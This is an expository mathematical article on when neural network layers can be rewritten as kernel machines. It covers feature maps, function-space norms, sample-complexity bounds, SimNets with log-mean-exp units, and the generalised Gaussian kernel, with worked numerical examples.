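# When a neural network layer is a kernel machine, and when it is not

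## Kernels, feature spaces and four meanings of "equivalent"

Neural networks and kernel machines both take an input vector x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and return a number that determines a label or serves as an estimate. A neural network computes this number in layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them. A kernel machine uses a similarity function, called a kernel, to compare x with each of a list of stored points, then adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a coefficient. In the standard setup, a person chooses the kernel beforehand, and training sets only the coefficients.

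Kernel machines have a tidier theory than neural networks. Training them is usually a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, and there are well-known bounds on the number of examples they need. Neural networks, however, have had most of the practical success since the early 2010s. Some network layers are kernel machines written in different notation, so at least part of the theory applies to them. Other layers look almost the same but cannot easily be rewritten as kernel machines. The answer for a given layer also depends on what "is a kernel machine" means. People have used the phrase for at least four different claims, which require a few definitions to state.

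### Units, layers and a linear output

A unit is an element of a network that turns its inputs into a single number. The textbook unit computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the input, w is a vector of weights, w·x is their inner product, b is an offset and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice of σ today is the ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0), or a smooth variant of it. More generally, a hidden unit compares x with a learned vector z, called its template, for example by taking their inner product or the distance between them.

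A hidden layer is a row of n such units that share an input and produce the values h₁(x), …, hₙ(x). In the simplest network the output is a weighted sum of these,

f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + … + aₙhₙ(x) + b.

This is linear in the hidden values, though not in x, and all the comparisons with kernel machines start from this linearity.

### A kernel and its feature map

Take inputs with two coordinates and the function K(x, z) = (x·z)². Multiplying out gives

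(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²,

which is an ordinary inner product between two longer vectors, φ(x) and φ(z), where

φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²).

For example, if x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), then x·z = 5 and its square is 25. The feature vectors are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their inner product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The map φ is the feature map of the kernel, and the three-dimensional space it maps into is the feature space. A linear rule in the feature space can be a curved rule in the original plane. For instance, the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 corresponds to a flat plane in the feature space.

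Three features are easy to write down, so the kernel saves no work here. It saves work when there are many features. Hanada (2026), in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of (1 + x·z)⁵ on inputs with 100 coordinates. This kernel corresponds to about 10⁸ features, but computing it takes only one inner product of length 100 and a fifth power. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − z|²/2σ²), where σ is now a width, has infinitely many features and takes no more work to compute.

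Not every similarity function has a feature map. The test, as *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) and most textbooks state it, is that K must be symmetric and that for any finite set of points x₁, …, x_N and any real numbers c₁, …, c_N,

Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

In other words, the table of kernel values on those points (the Gram matrix) must be positive semidefinite. If K is an inner product of feature vectors, this condition holds because the sum is the squared length of Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ), which cannot be negative. The converse also holds. The survey *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives a construction that uses functions as feature vectors. It maps each point x to the function K(·, x) and defines the inner product of K(·, x) and K(·, x′) to be K(x, x′). The inequality above makes this a valid inner product.

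### The function space and its norm

Every kernel has a function space, also called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It consists of all functions that are linear in the kernel's feature map, meaning f(x) = w·φ(x) for some vector w. For the kernel (x·z)² on two-dimensional inputs, the space contains every linear combination of x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, but it does not contain x₁ itself or any nonzero constant.

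Each function in the space has a norm, the length of the shortest w that produces it. A kernel can have several feature maps, and in some of them more than one w produces the same function. For example, (x·z)² can also be written with four features, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₂². Then (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½, 0) both give the function x₁x₂, and the second is shorter, with length 1/√2. In the three-feature version, the only choice is (0, 1/√2, 0), which has the same length. The norm depends on the kernel and the function, not on the choice of features.

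A function in the space can also appear as a sum of kernel values. Here

x₁x₂ = ¼K(x, (1, 1)) − ¼K(x, (1, −1)),

as one checks by expanding the two squares. For a sum Σ αᵢK(x, zᵢ) the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼK(zᵢ, zⱼ), which in this case comes to ½, in agreement with the length just found. The norm also limits how large the function can get, since |f(x)| is never more than the norm times √K(x, x).

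### Kernel machines, classical and reduced

A kernel machine is a predictor of this second form, a weighted sum of kernel values between the input and a list of stored points. Many definitions add an offset and allow a fixed function to be applied to the result, such as the sign function in a classifier. The support vector machine (SVM) is the best-known example.

In a classical kernel machine the stored points are the training examples. The function space may be infinite-dimensional and also contains sums over other points, but the representer theorem shows that the training examples are enough. If f minimises, over the whole function space, some measure of error on N training examples plus a penalty that increases with the norm of f, then f has the form Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with one term per training example. To see why, note that the vector w is the sum of a part in the span of φ(x₁), …, φ(x_N)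 and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part changes none of the values f(x₁), …, f(x_N), so it cannot reduce the error, but it makes w longer and so increases the penalty. It must therefore be zero in every minimiser. Kimeldorf and Wahba proved the theorem in a narrower setting in 1971, according to *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009). Hanada reaches the same form for squared error by a different argument. If gradient descent starts from w = 0, each step adds a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so w never leaves their span.

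The theorem thus reduces an infinite-dimensional search to a search for N coefficients. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the problem can still have several local minima, and that convexity is needed to rule them out. The usual losses and penalties are convex, which makes the search for the coefficients convex too.

*SimNets* (Cohen and Shashua, 2014) uses the term "reduced kernel machine" for a kernel machine that has a fixed number of stored points, which need not be training examples, so training can place them anywhere. The output is still linear in the coefficients but not in the positions of the points, and the training problem is generally no longer convex. A reduced machine looks much like a hidden layer, with its stored points serving as templates.

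### The kernel that always exists

It is easy to describe any network as a kernel machine. The output is linear in the last hidden layer, so take the hidden values as features, φ(x) = (h₁(x), …, hₙ(x)), and define K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). This is a valid kernel by construction, and the output lies in its function space. Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020), in *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, extend the idea to every layer by counting each nonlinearity as the first step of the next layer instead of the last step of its own. As they stress, the result is exact and holds for networks of finite width with all weights trained. But the kernel for the output layer contains the weights of the layers below, so it changes whenever those weights change.

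If the hidden layer is frozen, training only the output weights with the SVM's loss and penalty is exactly SVM training with the hidden layer as feature map, as Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*. They add that in a fully trained network the hidden layer changes over time. An experiment by Duan and colleagues suggests how much of the learning can happen through that change. They first trained the hidden layers of an image classifier on pairs of pictures from different classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They then froze those layers and trained the output on ten labelled pictures, one per class. The classifier reached 94.88% accuracy, against 94.93% with all 50,000 labels. The kernel machine on top had little left to learn, because training the hidden layers that define its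 kernel had already used class information.

For any given setting of the hidden weights, there is always a kernel that works. The stronger and more informative claim is that one kernel works for every setting, and this can be false. For example, a single ReLU unit with frozen weights w has the kernel max(w·x, 0)·max(w·x′, 0), whose function space contains only multiples of max(w·x, 0). Rotating w by even one degree gives a unit outside that space. A larger kernel's function space might contain both units and all the other rotations, which leaves the question of what using that kernel would require.

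### Four senses of equivalence

"This layer is equivalent to a kernel machine" can mean any of the following.

1. The layer's formula is a kernel sum over its own templates. The output equals Σ αⱼK(x, zⱼ), possibly inside a fixed increasing function, and training moves the templates and coefficients but leaves K alone. This makes the layer a reduced kernel machine. Cohen and Shashua showed it for certain layers that combine their units by log-mean-exp, the logarithm of an average of exponentials. They call the output unit a "neuron" in feature space, because its weight vector there is Σ αⱼφ(zⱼ).

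2. Every function the layer can compute, at any setting of its weights, lies in the function space of one fixed kernel, at some norm. The kernel need not be visible in the layer's formula.

3. Once training is over, one can rewrite the network as a kernel sum over the training examples. Chen and colleagues prove an approximate version for finite networks trained with a penalty on the squared weights, using the tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how the output at each responds to small changes in the weights. They also mention an earlier rewriting of this type in which the coefficients themselves depend on the input, and warn that such an object can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Nothing in this sense requires the kernel to exist before the labels come in.

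4. A method with a fixed kernel learns the same targets as the layer, to the same accuracy, at comparable cost, chiefly in the number of training examples.

Sense 1 implies sense 2, at least before any outer function is applied, because a kernel sum over any points belongs to the kernel's function space. Few other implications hold without further conditions. "No single kernel can capture this layer" can therefore mean four different things, and a proof of one may not settle the others. For example, a layer whose formula lacks the form that sense 1 requires can still satisfy sense 2 with a kernel that is not obvious from the formula.

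### Why the norm matters

Sense 2 means little without its last three words, "at some norm". Suppose the inputs are the 2ᵈ strings of d bits, where each bit is +1 or −1. Let K(x, x′) be 1 when the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. This is a valid kernel, and its function space contains every function on those inputs, including any that a layer could compute. But it is useless for learning, because a classical machine with this kernel returns zero on every input that was not in the training set. The norm reflects this problem. The squared norm of f is the sum of f(x)² over all inputs, which is 2ᵈ for a function with values ±1.

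The standard bound, from Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, turns the norm into a number of examples. Consider all kernel sums of norm at most B, with the kernel scaled so that K(x, x) ≤ 1. (Some scaling is necessary, since multiplying the kernel by a constant changes every norm.) With high probability over N random training examples, every one of these functions satisfies

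error rate ≤ training cost + 4B/(γ√N) + a term without B that also shrinks like 1/√N.

The training loss counts wrong answers in full and right answers partially if they clear zero by less than a margin γ, with more weight the closer they are to zero. Keeping the middle term below ε requires N ≥ 16B²/(γ²ε²) examples, so the number needed grows with the square of the norm B. For γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 160,000 examples at a norm of 10 and 16 million at a norm of 100. The constants are pessimistic, so the scaling is more informative than the exact counts.

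The proof works by bounding how well the best function in the class could match N random labels sᵢ = ±1. For f(x) = w·φ(x), the match is w·Σ sᵢφ(xᵢ), which is at most B times the length of the summed vector. Random signs mostly cancel, so that length is around √N instead of N, and dividing by N leaves B/√N. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the feature space, so it holds even with infinitely many features. It also doesn't depend on where the stored points are, so it covers reduced machines too, and *Learning primal-dual sparse kernel machines* (2021) uses a bound of this type for a machine that learns its points. The bound limits the gap between training and test performance, but it doesn't guarantee that a non-convex search will find a good function.

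It is also only an upper bound, so a high-norm function need not be hard to learn, although *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that low-norm functions are easy to learn and high-norm ones hard. For example, the kernel K(x, x′) = 1 + η²xx′, for numbers x between −1 and 1, has features 1 and ηx, so the function f(x) = x has norm 1/η. With η = 0.001, the bound on the number of examples is about a million times as large as for a function of norm 1. Yet two noise-free examples are enough to determine the function, because the feature space has only two dimensions.

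Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, distinguish the number of examples that suffice by a norm-based guarantee from the number a kernel method actually needs. The first matches the squared norm up to constants, in both directions. For the second, they prove a lower bound based on the number of features instead. The bound follows from the representer theorem, which implies that a kernel machine trained on m examples uses at most m directions of its feature space. So if m examples are enough to learn every target in a class, then m features (possibly chosen at random) are enough to approximate every target.

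Their bound is large for the parity functions, each of which multiplies together some subset of the d bits. Any method with a fixed kernel needs more than (1 − 2ε)·2ᵈ examples to learn all of them to squared loss ε (half the squared error) when inputs are uniformly random. For 30 bits and ε = 0.01, that is over a billion examples. A learner that treats the task as linear equations modulo 2 needs a few more than 30. All the parities lie in the function space of the identical-or-not kernel above, so sense 2 holds for them, but sense 4 fails for every kernel.

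A proof that no small feature space contains a layer's functions does not establish that kernel methods cannot learn them, because learning only requires approximation. Kamath and colleagues give a class of 2ᵈ functions that no feature map can represent exactly with fewer than 2 to the power c·d^¼ features, for some constant c > 0. Yet random feature maps with on the order of d⁴/ε features represent each function with an error rate of at most ε. This gap between exact and approximate representation is in the number of features, and the construction relies on extremely large weights. Kamath and colleagues left open whether there is a comparable gap in norm when the kernel has to work for every distribution of inputs.

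## Inner-product templates and the exponential kernel

The similarity network, or SimNet, is the clearest example of sense 1, where a layer's formula is a kernel sum over its own templates. Cohen and Shashua designed it to generalise the convolutional network. In its basic version, each hidden unit measures how similar the input is to a template, and an output unit combines these similarities by log-mean-exp.

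### The similarity operator

Each hidden unit has a template z and similarity weights u, which are non-negative numbers, one per coordinate. It returns

u₁φ(x₁, z₁) + … + u_dφ(x_d, z_d),

where φ scores the match in a single coordinate. Cohen and Shashua consider two choices of φ. One is −|xᵢ − zᵢ|^p, which compares by distance and leads to the generalised Gaussian kernel. The other is the product xᵢzᵢ. With products, the similarity weights add nothing, because uᵢxᵢzᵢ = xᵢ(uᵢzᵢ) and the template can absorb them. Setting them all to 1 leaves the inner product x·z, which is also what a convolutional layer computes on each patch of an image.

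### Log-mean-exp and its limits

The output unit applies the operator that Cohen and Shashua call MEX,

MEX_β{c₁, …, cₙ} = (1/β) ln[(exp(βc₁) + … + exp(βcₙ))/n].

The parameter β can be any number except zero. For the three values 1, 2 and 6, whose mean is 3, it has this effect:

| β | −10 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEX of 1, 2 and 6 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.93 | 5.89 |

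As β grows, MEX tends to the maximum. To see this, let m be the largest value and take exp(βm) out of the sum, which gives

MEX_β = m + (1/β) ln[(exp(β(c₁ − m)) + … + exp(β(cₙ − m)))/n].

Every exponential here is at most 1 and at least one equals 1, so the logarithm lies between −ln n and 0. For positive β, MEX therefore lies between the maximum minus (ln n)/β and the maximum. When β is close to zero, exp(βc) is about 1 + βc, so the average of the exponentials is about 1 plus β times the mean of the values. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β then gives approximately the mean. For negative β, MEX_β of the values equals minus MEX₋β of the negated values, so it tends to the minimum as β goes to −∞.

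Asadi and Littman (2016) study the same operator in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* and call it "mellowmax". They show that its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. The operator's derivative with respect to cᵢ is exp(βcᵢ) divided by the sum of all n exponentials. These derivatives are positive, add up to 1, and have the same form as the weights in softmax attention.

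Without the division by n, the operator is the more familiar log-sum-exp, which is larger by (ln n)/β and so has no limit as β approaches 0. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *Deep SimNets*, give another reason for choosing MEX: taking it within groups of equal size and then across the groups gives the same result as taking it over all the values at once. They knew of no other smooth function that has this property and generalises both the maximum and the average.

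### ReLU, max pooling and maxout

A MEX unit can add a learned offset b to each of its inputs and include a constant in the list. Several standard operations are limits of such units as β goes to infinity.

- The ReLU is the limit of MEX over the two values c and 0. At finite β the unit computes (1/β) ln[(1 + exp(βc))/2]. For β = 1 this is the softplus function, a common smooth version of the ReLU, lowered by ln 2. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats log-sum-exp as a generalisation of softplus for this reason.
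- Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image. It is the limit of MEX over the values in the region, with no offsets.
- A maxout unit, which Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Maxout Networks*, returns the largest of the numbers x·z_l + b_l, where training sets both the templates and the offsets. It is the limit of a layer of inner-product units followed by MEX with offsets. With 10 templates and β = 10, the difference between the two is at most (ln 10)/10, or about 0.23.

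### The output unit as a neuron in feature space

Now fix β at some positive value and take n hidden units with templates z₁, …, zₙ. The output is

h(x) = MEX_β{x·z₁ + b₁, …, x·zₙ + bₙ}

= (1/β) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(β(x·z_l + b_l))]

= (1/β) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(βb_l) exp(βx·z_l)].

Write α_l = exp(βb_l), K(x, z) = exp(βx·z) and σ(t) = (1/β) ln(t/n). Then

h(x) = σ(Σ α_l K(x, z_l)).

K is the exponential kernel. Let ψ be its feature map, so that K(x, z_l) = ψ(x)·ψ(z_l). The sum is linear in ψ(x), and so

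h(x) = σ(w·ψ(x)), where w = Σ α_l ψ(z_l).

This has the form of a textbook unit with ψ(x) in place of x, which is why it is called a "neuron" in feature space. Since σ is increasing for positive β, comparing h with a threshold is equivalent to comparing the kernel sum with another threshold. The derivation is exact and holds for any number of templates and any template and offset values.

Cohen and colleagues also describe MEX as an inner product "in log-space". Each hidden value times β is the logarithm of a kernel value, and each offset times β is the logarithm of a coefficient. Adding these logarithms multiplies the kernel value by the coefficient. MEX then sums the products and takes the logarithm of the sum.

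The result doesn't extend to ordinary convolutional networks, even though their hidden units compute the same inner products. A ReLU layer applies its nonlinearity to each inner product separately and then sums the results with weights of either sign, so its formula contains no sum of terms exp(βx·z_l). The derivation also doesn't apply to maxout itself. It holds at every finite β, but exp(βx·z) diverges as β goes to infinity whenever x·z is positive, so there is no limiting kernel.

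### The features of the exponential kernel

The power series of the exponential function gives the features explicitly:

exp(βx·z) = 1 + βx·z + β²(x·z)²/2! + β³(x·z)³/3! + …

Each power (x·z)^k is an inner product of monomials of degree k, as the earlier example (x·z)² showed for degree 2. The coefficients β^k/k! are positive, so their square roots can go into the features. *Improved Random Features for Dot Product Kernels* (2022) uses the same argument for any function of x·z whose power series has no negative coefficients. For inputs with two coordinates, the features are

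√(β^(a+b)/(a! b!)) · x₁^a x₂^b, for a, b = 0, 1, 2, …

The exponential kernel has one feature for every monomial, including the constant 1. If β is negative, the odd-degree coefficients in the expansion are negative, so exp(βx·z) is not a kernel. A unit with negative β is still a kernel sum, because exp(−γx·z) = exp(γx·(−z)) with γ = −β, but its stored points are the negated templates and σ is decreasing.

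The weights β^k/k! eventually shrink very fast, though not always from the start. For β = 1 they are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on. For β = 5 they rise to about 26 at degrees 4 and 5, then fall to about 0.02 by degree 15. A smaller weight on a degree gives the monomials of that degree larger norms. At β = 1 the function x₁x₂ has norm 1, while x₁⁵ has norm √120, or about 11. Every polynomial belongs to the kernel's function space, but those with large high-degree terms have large norms.

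In *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel*, Cotter, Keshet and Srebro (2011) compute with these monomials by cutting the series off at some degree r, which leaves (d + r)!/(d! r!) features for inputs with d coordinates. With 100 coordinates and degree 5, that is about 10⁸ features, the same number as for the kernel (1 + x·z)⁵. They obtain the Gaussian kernel's features by multiplying each of these features by exp(−β|x|²/2), which gives every feature vector length 1.

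Without that factor, feature vectors can be very long, since K(x, x) = exp(β|x|²). For inputs of length up to 3 and β = 1, Bartlett and Mendelson's bound requires a scaling that multiplies squared norms by e⁹, which raises the number of examples it calls for by a factor of about 8,100.

### A worked example

Let β = 1, with templates (1, 0) and (0, 1) and offsets 0 and ln 2, and let the input be (1, 0). The inner products are 1 and 0, and adding the offsets gives 1 and 0.693. The network's own formula then yields

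ln[(exp(1) + exp(0.693))/2] = ln[(2.718 + 2)/2] ≈ 0.858.

On the kernel side, the coefficients are α₁ = exp(0) = 1 and α₂ = exp(ln 2) = 2, and the kernel values are K(x, z₁) = e and K(x, z₂) = 1. The kernel sum is e + 2 ≈ 4.718, and σ(4.718) = ln(4.718/2) ≈ 0.858.

The vector w is also easy to write down in this case. The template (1, 0) has nonzero features only for the powers of x₁, and (0, 1) only for the powers of x₂. So w has the entry 1 + 2 = 3 for the constant feature, 1/√k! for each x₁^k, 2/√k! for each x₂^k, and 0 for every mixed monomial such as x₁x₂. Its inner product with ψ(1, 0) is

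3 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = 3 + (e − 1) = e + 2,

as before. Stopping at degree 4 already gives an output of 0.856.

Because w has infinitely many entries, a program would normally keep the templates and never compute w. Hoover, Chau and colleagues (2024) found that a finite approximation of w can still be useful in *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features*. They study networks that recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy by reducing an energy function. One such function is −(1/β) ln Σ exp(βx·z_l), with the patterns as templates and the input scaled to length 1. Apart from its sign and a constant, this is the SimNet output with zero offsets. They replace ψ with a finite list of random features whose inner products approximate the kernel, then store only the sum of the patterns' feature vectors. The length of this sum doesn't depend on the number of patterns. In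 one demonstration, 200,000 numbers replaced 20 colour images of 12,288 values each, reducing storage by about a fifth.

### Positive coefficients

The coefficients α_l = exp(βb_l) are always positive, so a single output unit can use only those vectors w in feature space that are positively weighted sums of template vectors. These vectors form a cone, a set closed under addition and multiplication by positive numbers. For example, every ψ(z) has a 1 in its constant coordinate, so w cannot have a negative entry there. Cohen and Shashua describe the single output as a two-class reduced SVM and note that its coefficients are non-negative. That makes it a restricted SVM, because an ordinary one gives coefficients of opposite signs to the stored points of the two classes.

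The restriction makes h convex in x, because the logarithm of a positive sum of exponentials is always convex, as Calafiore, Gaubert and Possieri (2018) point out in *Log-sum-exp neural networks and posynomial models…*. The slope of h at x is an average of the templates, weighted towards those with the largest values of x·z_l + b_l. As x moves in some direction, the weight shifts towards templates with larger components in that direction, so the slope in that direction cannot decrease. They also prove that such functions can approximate any continuous convex function on a bounded, closed convex region, given enough templates and a large enough β.

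A convex function cannot be high at a point and low on both sides of it, so no single unit can put x = 0 above a threshold and both x = 1 and x = −1 below it. A kernel machine with negative coefficients can. With β = 1, the sum −K(x, 1) − K(x, −1) is −2 at x = 0 and about −3.09 at x = ±1, so a threshold of −2.5 separates them. *Non-parametric Models for Non-negative Functions* (Marteau-Ferey, Bach and Rudi, 2020) describes the same problem for the Gaussian kernel. Without negative coefficients, kernel terms cannot cancel, so the sum cannot closely approximate a function narrower than the kernel.

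With several classes, the restriction on decisions disappears. The SimNet classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. The outputs share the same templates and β, but each has its own offsets. Since σ is increasing and the same for every class, the predicted class is the class r with the largest kernel sum Σ α_rl K(x, z_l). Any reduced multiclass SVM on these templates has an equivalent SimNet, even if some of the SVM's coefficients are negative. Adding a large enough constant c to every coefficient makes them all positive. This increases every class's sum by the same amount, c Σ K(x, z_l), so the same class still has the largest sum. The logarithms of the new coefficients, divided by β, are the offsets of the equivalent SimNet.

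In the one-dimensional example, suppose class A should win at 0 and class B at ±1, and the templates are 1, −1 and 0. The template 0 always has kernel value 1, so its coefficient acts as a constant. The coefficients (−1, −1, 0) for A and (0, 0, −2.5) for B reproduce the rule above. Adding 3 to every coefficient gives (2, 2, 3) for A and (3, 3, 0.5) for B. The sums are then 7 for A and 6.5 for B at x = 0, and 9.17 for A and 9.76 for B at x = ±1, so the right class still wins at all three points.

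The added constant changes the outputs because they are logarithms of these sums. At x = 0, A's output exceeds B's by only ln(7/6.5), or about 0.07, and a larger constant would make the gap smaller. The equivalence therefore holds for the predicted class but not for the value of a loss that depends on the size of the gap, such as the softmax loss Cohen and Shashua used in training.

The difference between two outputs can also approximate many more functions than either output alone. Calafiore, Gaubert and Possieri (2019), in *A Universal Approximation Result for Difference of log-sum-exp Neural Networks*, show that such differences can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed convex region. One of their examples is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The ramp isn't convex, but it equals max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and log-sum-exp can approximate each term. Goodfellow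 and colleagues had earlier given a similar argument for two maxout units.

### Training the templates and β

The SimNet and the reduced SVM can make the same set of decisions, but finding a good one is harder than training a classical SVM, because the search is not convex once the stored points can move. In *Building Sparse Large Margin Classifiers*, Wu, Schölkopf and Bakir (2005) trained an SVM with w constrained to be a combination of a set number of vectors ψ(z_l), where the points z_l could move. When the points are fixed, the problem is convex, because it amounts to training an SVM in the part of feature space they span. Wu and colleagues solved this problem exactly for each placement of the points and improved the placement by gradient descent. On seven classification benchmarks, with a Gaussian kernel, they matched the accuracy of a full SVM fairly closely while storing a tenth as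 many points.

SimNet training is further from the SVM problem. Even with frozen templates, the softmax loss is not convex in the offsets. Suppose two templates in the correct class match an input equally well and have equal offsets. Raising either offset and lowering the other by the same amount increases the sum of their exponentials, which lowers the loss. The loss therefore has a peak between two lower points, which a convex function cannot have. Cohen and Shashua also penalised large offsets, which pulls each α_l towards 1, whereas the SVM penalty pulls w towards zero.

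The parameter β can be learned too, and changing it changes the kernel. For inner-product templates, though, this matters less than it seems to, because

exp(βx·z) = exp(x·(βz)).

A kernel sum with any positive β is also a kernel sum with β = 1 whose templates are β times as long. One fixed kernel therefore covers every positive β in sense 2, and the set of possible class decisions doesn't depend on β if the templates can have any length. The norm does depend on the kernel. For a template of length 1 and β = 3, the function exp(3x·z) has squared norm e³, about 20, under its own kernel, but e⁹, about 8,100, under the kernel with β = 1. With distance templates, lengthening the template doesn't have the same effect as increasing β, because the input would have to be rescaled as well.

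## Distance templates with fixed weights and the generalised Gaussian kernel

A SimNet's hidden units can also compare by distance. With every similarity weight equal to 1, a unit with template z returns

−(|x₁ − z₁|^p + … + |x_d − z_d|^p),

which is zero when the input equals the template and negative otherwise. The exponent p is a positive number, held fixed here. The derivation for inner products goes through unchanged with this quantity in place of x·z. The output is

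h(x) = σ(Σ α_l K(x, z_l)), with K(x, z) = exp(−β Σᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|^p),

and σ and the positive coefficients α_l = exp(βb_l) are the same as before. The layer is therefore a reduced kernel machine in sense 1, provided that K is a kernel. Cohen and Shashua call it the generalised Gaussian kernel and state that it is one exactly when p is at most 2.

Since K(x, x) = 1 whatever the value of p, Bartlett and Mendelson's bound applies without any rescaling.

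With p = 2, the sum is the squared Euclidean distance and K is the Gaussian kernel. With p = 1, K is what Cohen and Shashua and *On Power-law Kernels, corresponding Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space and Applications* (2012) call the Laplacian kernel. Other papers, such as *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026), define the Laplace kernel as the exponential of minus an unsquared Euclidean-type distance. The two definitions agree when the inputs have only one coordinate. For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) with β = 1, the first gives exp(−2), or about 0.14, and the second gives exp(−√2), or about 0.24. Both are kernels, but only the first belongs to the family above.

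### Radial basis function networks

The Gaussian case is older than SimNets. In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit computes a fixed function of the Euclidean distance between the input and a stored point, called its centre. The output is a sum of these values, each multiplied by a coefficient. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, trace the design to interpolation. The original method places one centre on each of N data points and solves N linear equations for the coefficients, which takes on the order of N³ steps. In 1988, Broomhead and Lowe proposed using fewer centres and fitting the coefficients by least squares. Poggio and Girosi adjust the centres as well, using gradient descent, and allow an invertible function after the final sum. A SimNet output with p = 2 is one of their networks, with a logarithm at the end and only positive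 coefficients.

But some radial basis function networks are not kernel machines. One of the unit functions on their list is √(c² + r²), where r is the distance and c a constant. It can interpolate any set of distinct data points. However, for two points at distance r, the table of values has c on the diagonal and √(c² + r²) off it. Its determinant is therefore −r², and a positive semidefinite table cannot have a negative determinant.

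Poggio and Girosi derive many of their unit functions from a penalty on roughness. In one dimension, penalising the squares of f and its first derivative gives units exp(−|x − z|), while the Gaussian comes from a penalty on derivatives of every order. Up to a constant, each penalty is the squared norm in the corresponding kernel's function space. For exp(−|x − z|) the squared norm is half the integral of f² + f′², so the space contains functions with kinks. The Gaussian kernel's space contains only functions with derivatives of all orders.

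They also point out that the Gaussian is the only function of Euclidean distance that splits into a product of one factor per coordinate. The generalised Gaussian kernel splits this way for every p. So when there is more than one coordinate, p = 2 is the only member of the family that depends on Euclidean distance alone, and the only one whose values stay the same when all inputs and templates rotate together.

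That can be a reason to choose another p for tabular data, where each column usually has its own meaning and a rotation mixes the columns. For this reason, *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tunes over the kernels exp(−‖x − x′‖_p^q / L^q), where ‖·‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers and L is a scale. Setting q = p gives the generalised Gaussian kernel. The method was the most accurate of 32 on a benchmark of 100 regression datasets, but it also adapts the kernel to the labels and splits the data with a tree, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing p.

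### Why p cannot exceed 2

If K has a feature map ψ, the squared distance between two feature vectors is

|ψ(x) − ψ(z)|² = K(x, x) − 2K(x, z) + K(z, z) = 2 − 2K(x, z).

For p = 4, β = 0.1 and the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the kernel value is exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 between neighbours and exp(−1.6) ≈ 0.202 between the two ends. In feature space, ψ(0) would then be 0.44 away from both ψ(−1) and ψ(1), which would be 1.26 away from each other. This violates the triangle inequality, because the route through ψ(0) has length only 0.87. So no feature space exists for this similarity, not even an infinite-dimensional one.

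The definition of a kernel gives the same verdict. With coefficients (1, −2, 1) on the three points, the quadratic form is

Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 6 − 8 exp(−β) + 2 exp(−2^p β).

It would have to equal the squared length of ψ(−1) − 2ψ(0) + ψ(1). For small β, replacing each exponential by its first-order approximation gives 2β(4 − 2^p), which has the sign of 4 − 2^p and so turns negative once p exceeds 2. The values for β = 0.1 are:

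| p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quadratic form | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.34 | −0.83 |
| First-order approximation | 0.40 | 0 | −0.80 | −2.40 |

The approximation is poor for p = 4 because 2^p β = 1.6 is not small, but it has the right sign. When p is closer to the threshold, β has to be smaller for the form to be negative at these three points. At p = 2.1 the form is still positive for β = 0.1, but it is about −0.004 for β = 0.01.

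A larger β doesn't make the kernel positive semidefinite. For p = 4, the table on −1, 0 and 1 becomes positive semidefinite from about β = 0.345 upwards. But the table depends only on the products β|xᵢ − xⱼ|^p, so moving the points closer together offsets the larger β. The points −0.1, 0 and 0.1 at β = 1,000 give the same table as −1, 0 and 1 at β = 0.1, which is not positive semidefinite. With more coordinates, placing the three points on one axis gives the same failure.

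*Kernel Methods on Riemannian Manifolds with Gaussian RBF Kernels* (2014) gives the general rule behind this first-order test. For a symmetric dissimilarity D, the function exp(−βD) is a kernel for every β > 0 exactly when Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼD(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0 for all points and all coefficients that add up to zero. If exp(−βD) is a kernel for all sufficiently small β, it is a kernel for every β > 0. In the example, the coefficients add up to zero and the double sum is 2(2^p − 4).

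One counterexample rules out every p above 2, but proving that every p up to 2 works requires a theorem, for which Cohen and Shashua cite a textbook. The result goes back to Schoenberg's *Metric Spaces and Positive Definite Functions* (1938). In the form that Poggio and Girosi give, the theorem says that g(r²), with r the Euclidean distance, is a kernel in every number of dimensions exactly when the derivatives of g alternate in sign, meaning that g is never negative, its first derivative is never positive, its second is never negative, and so on.

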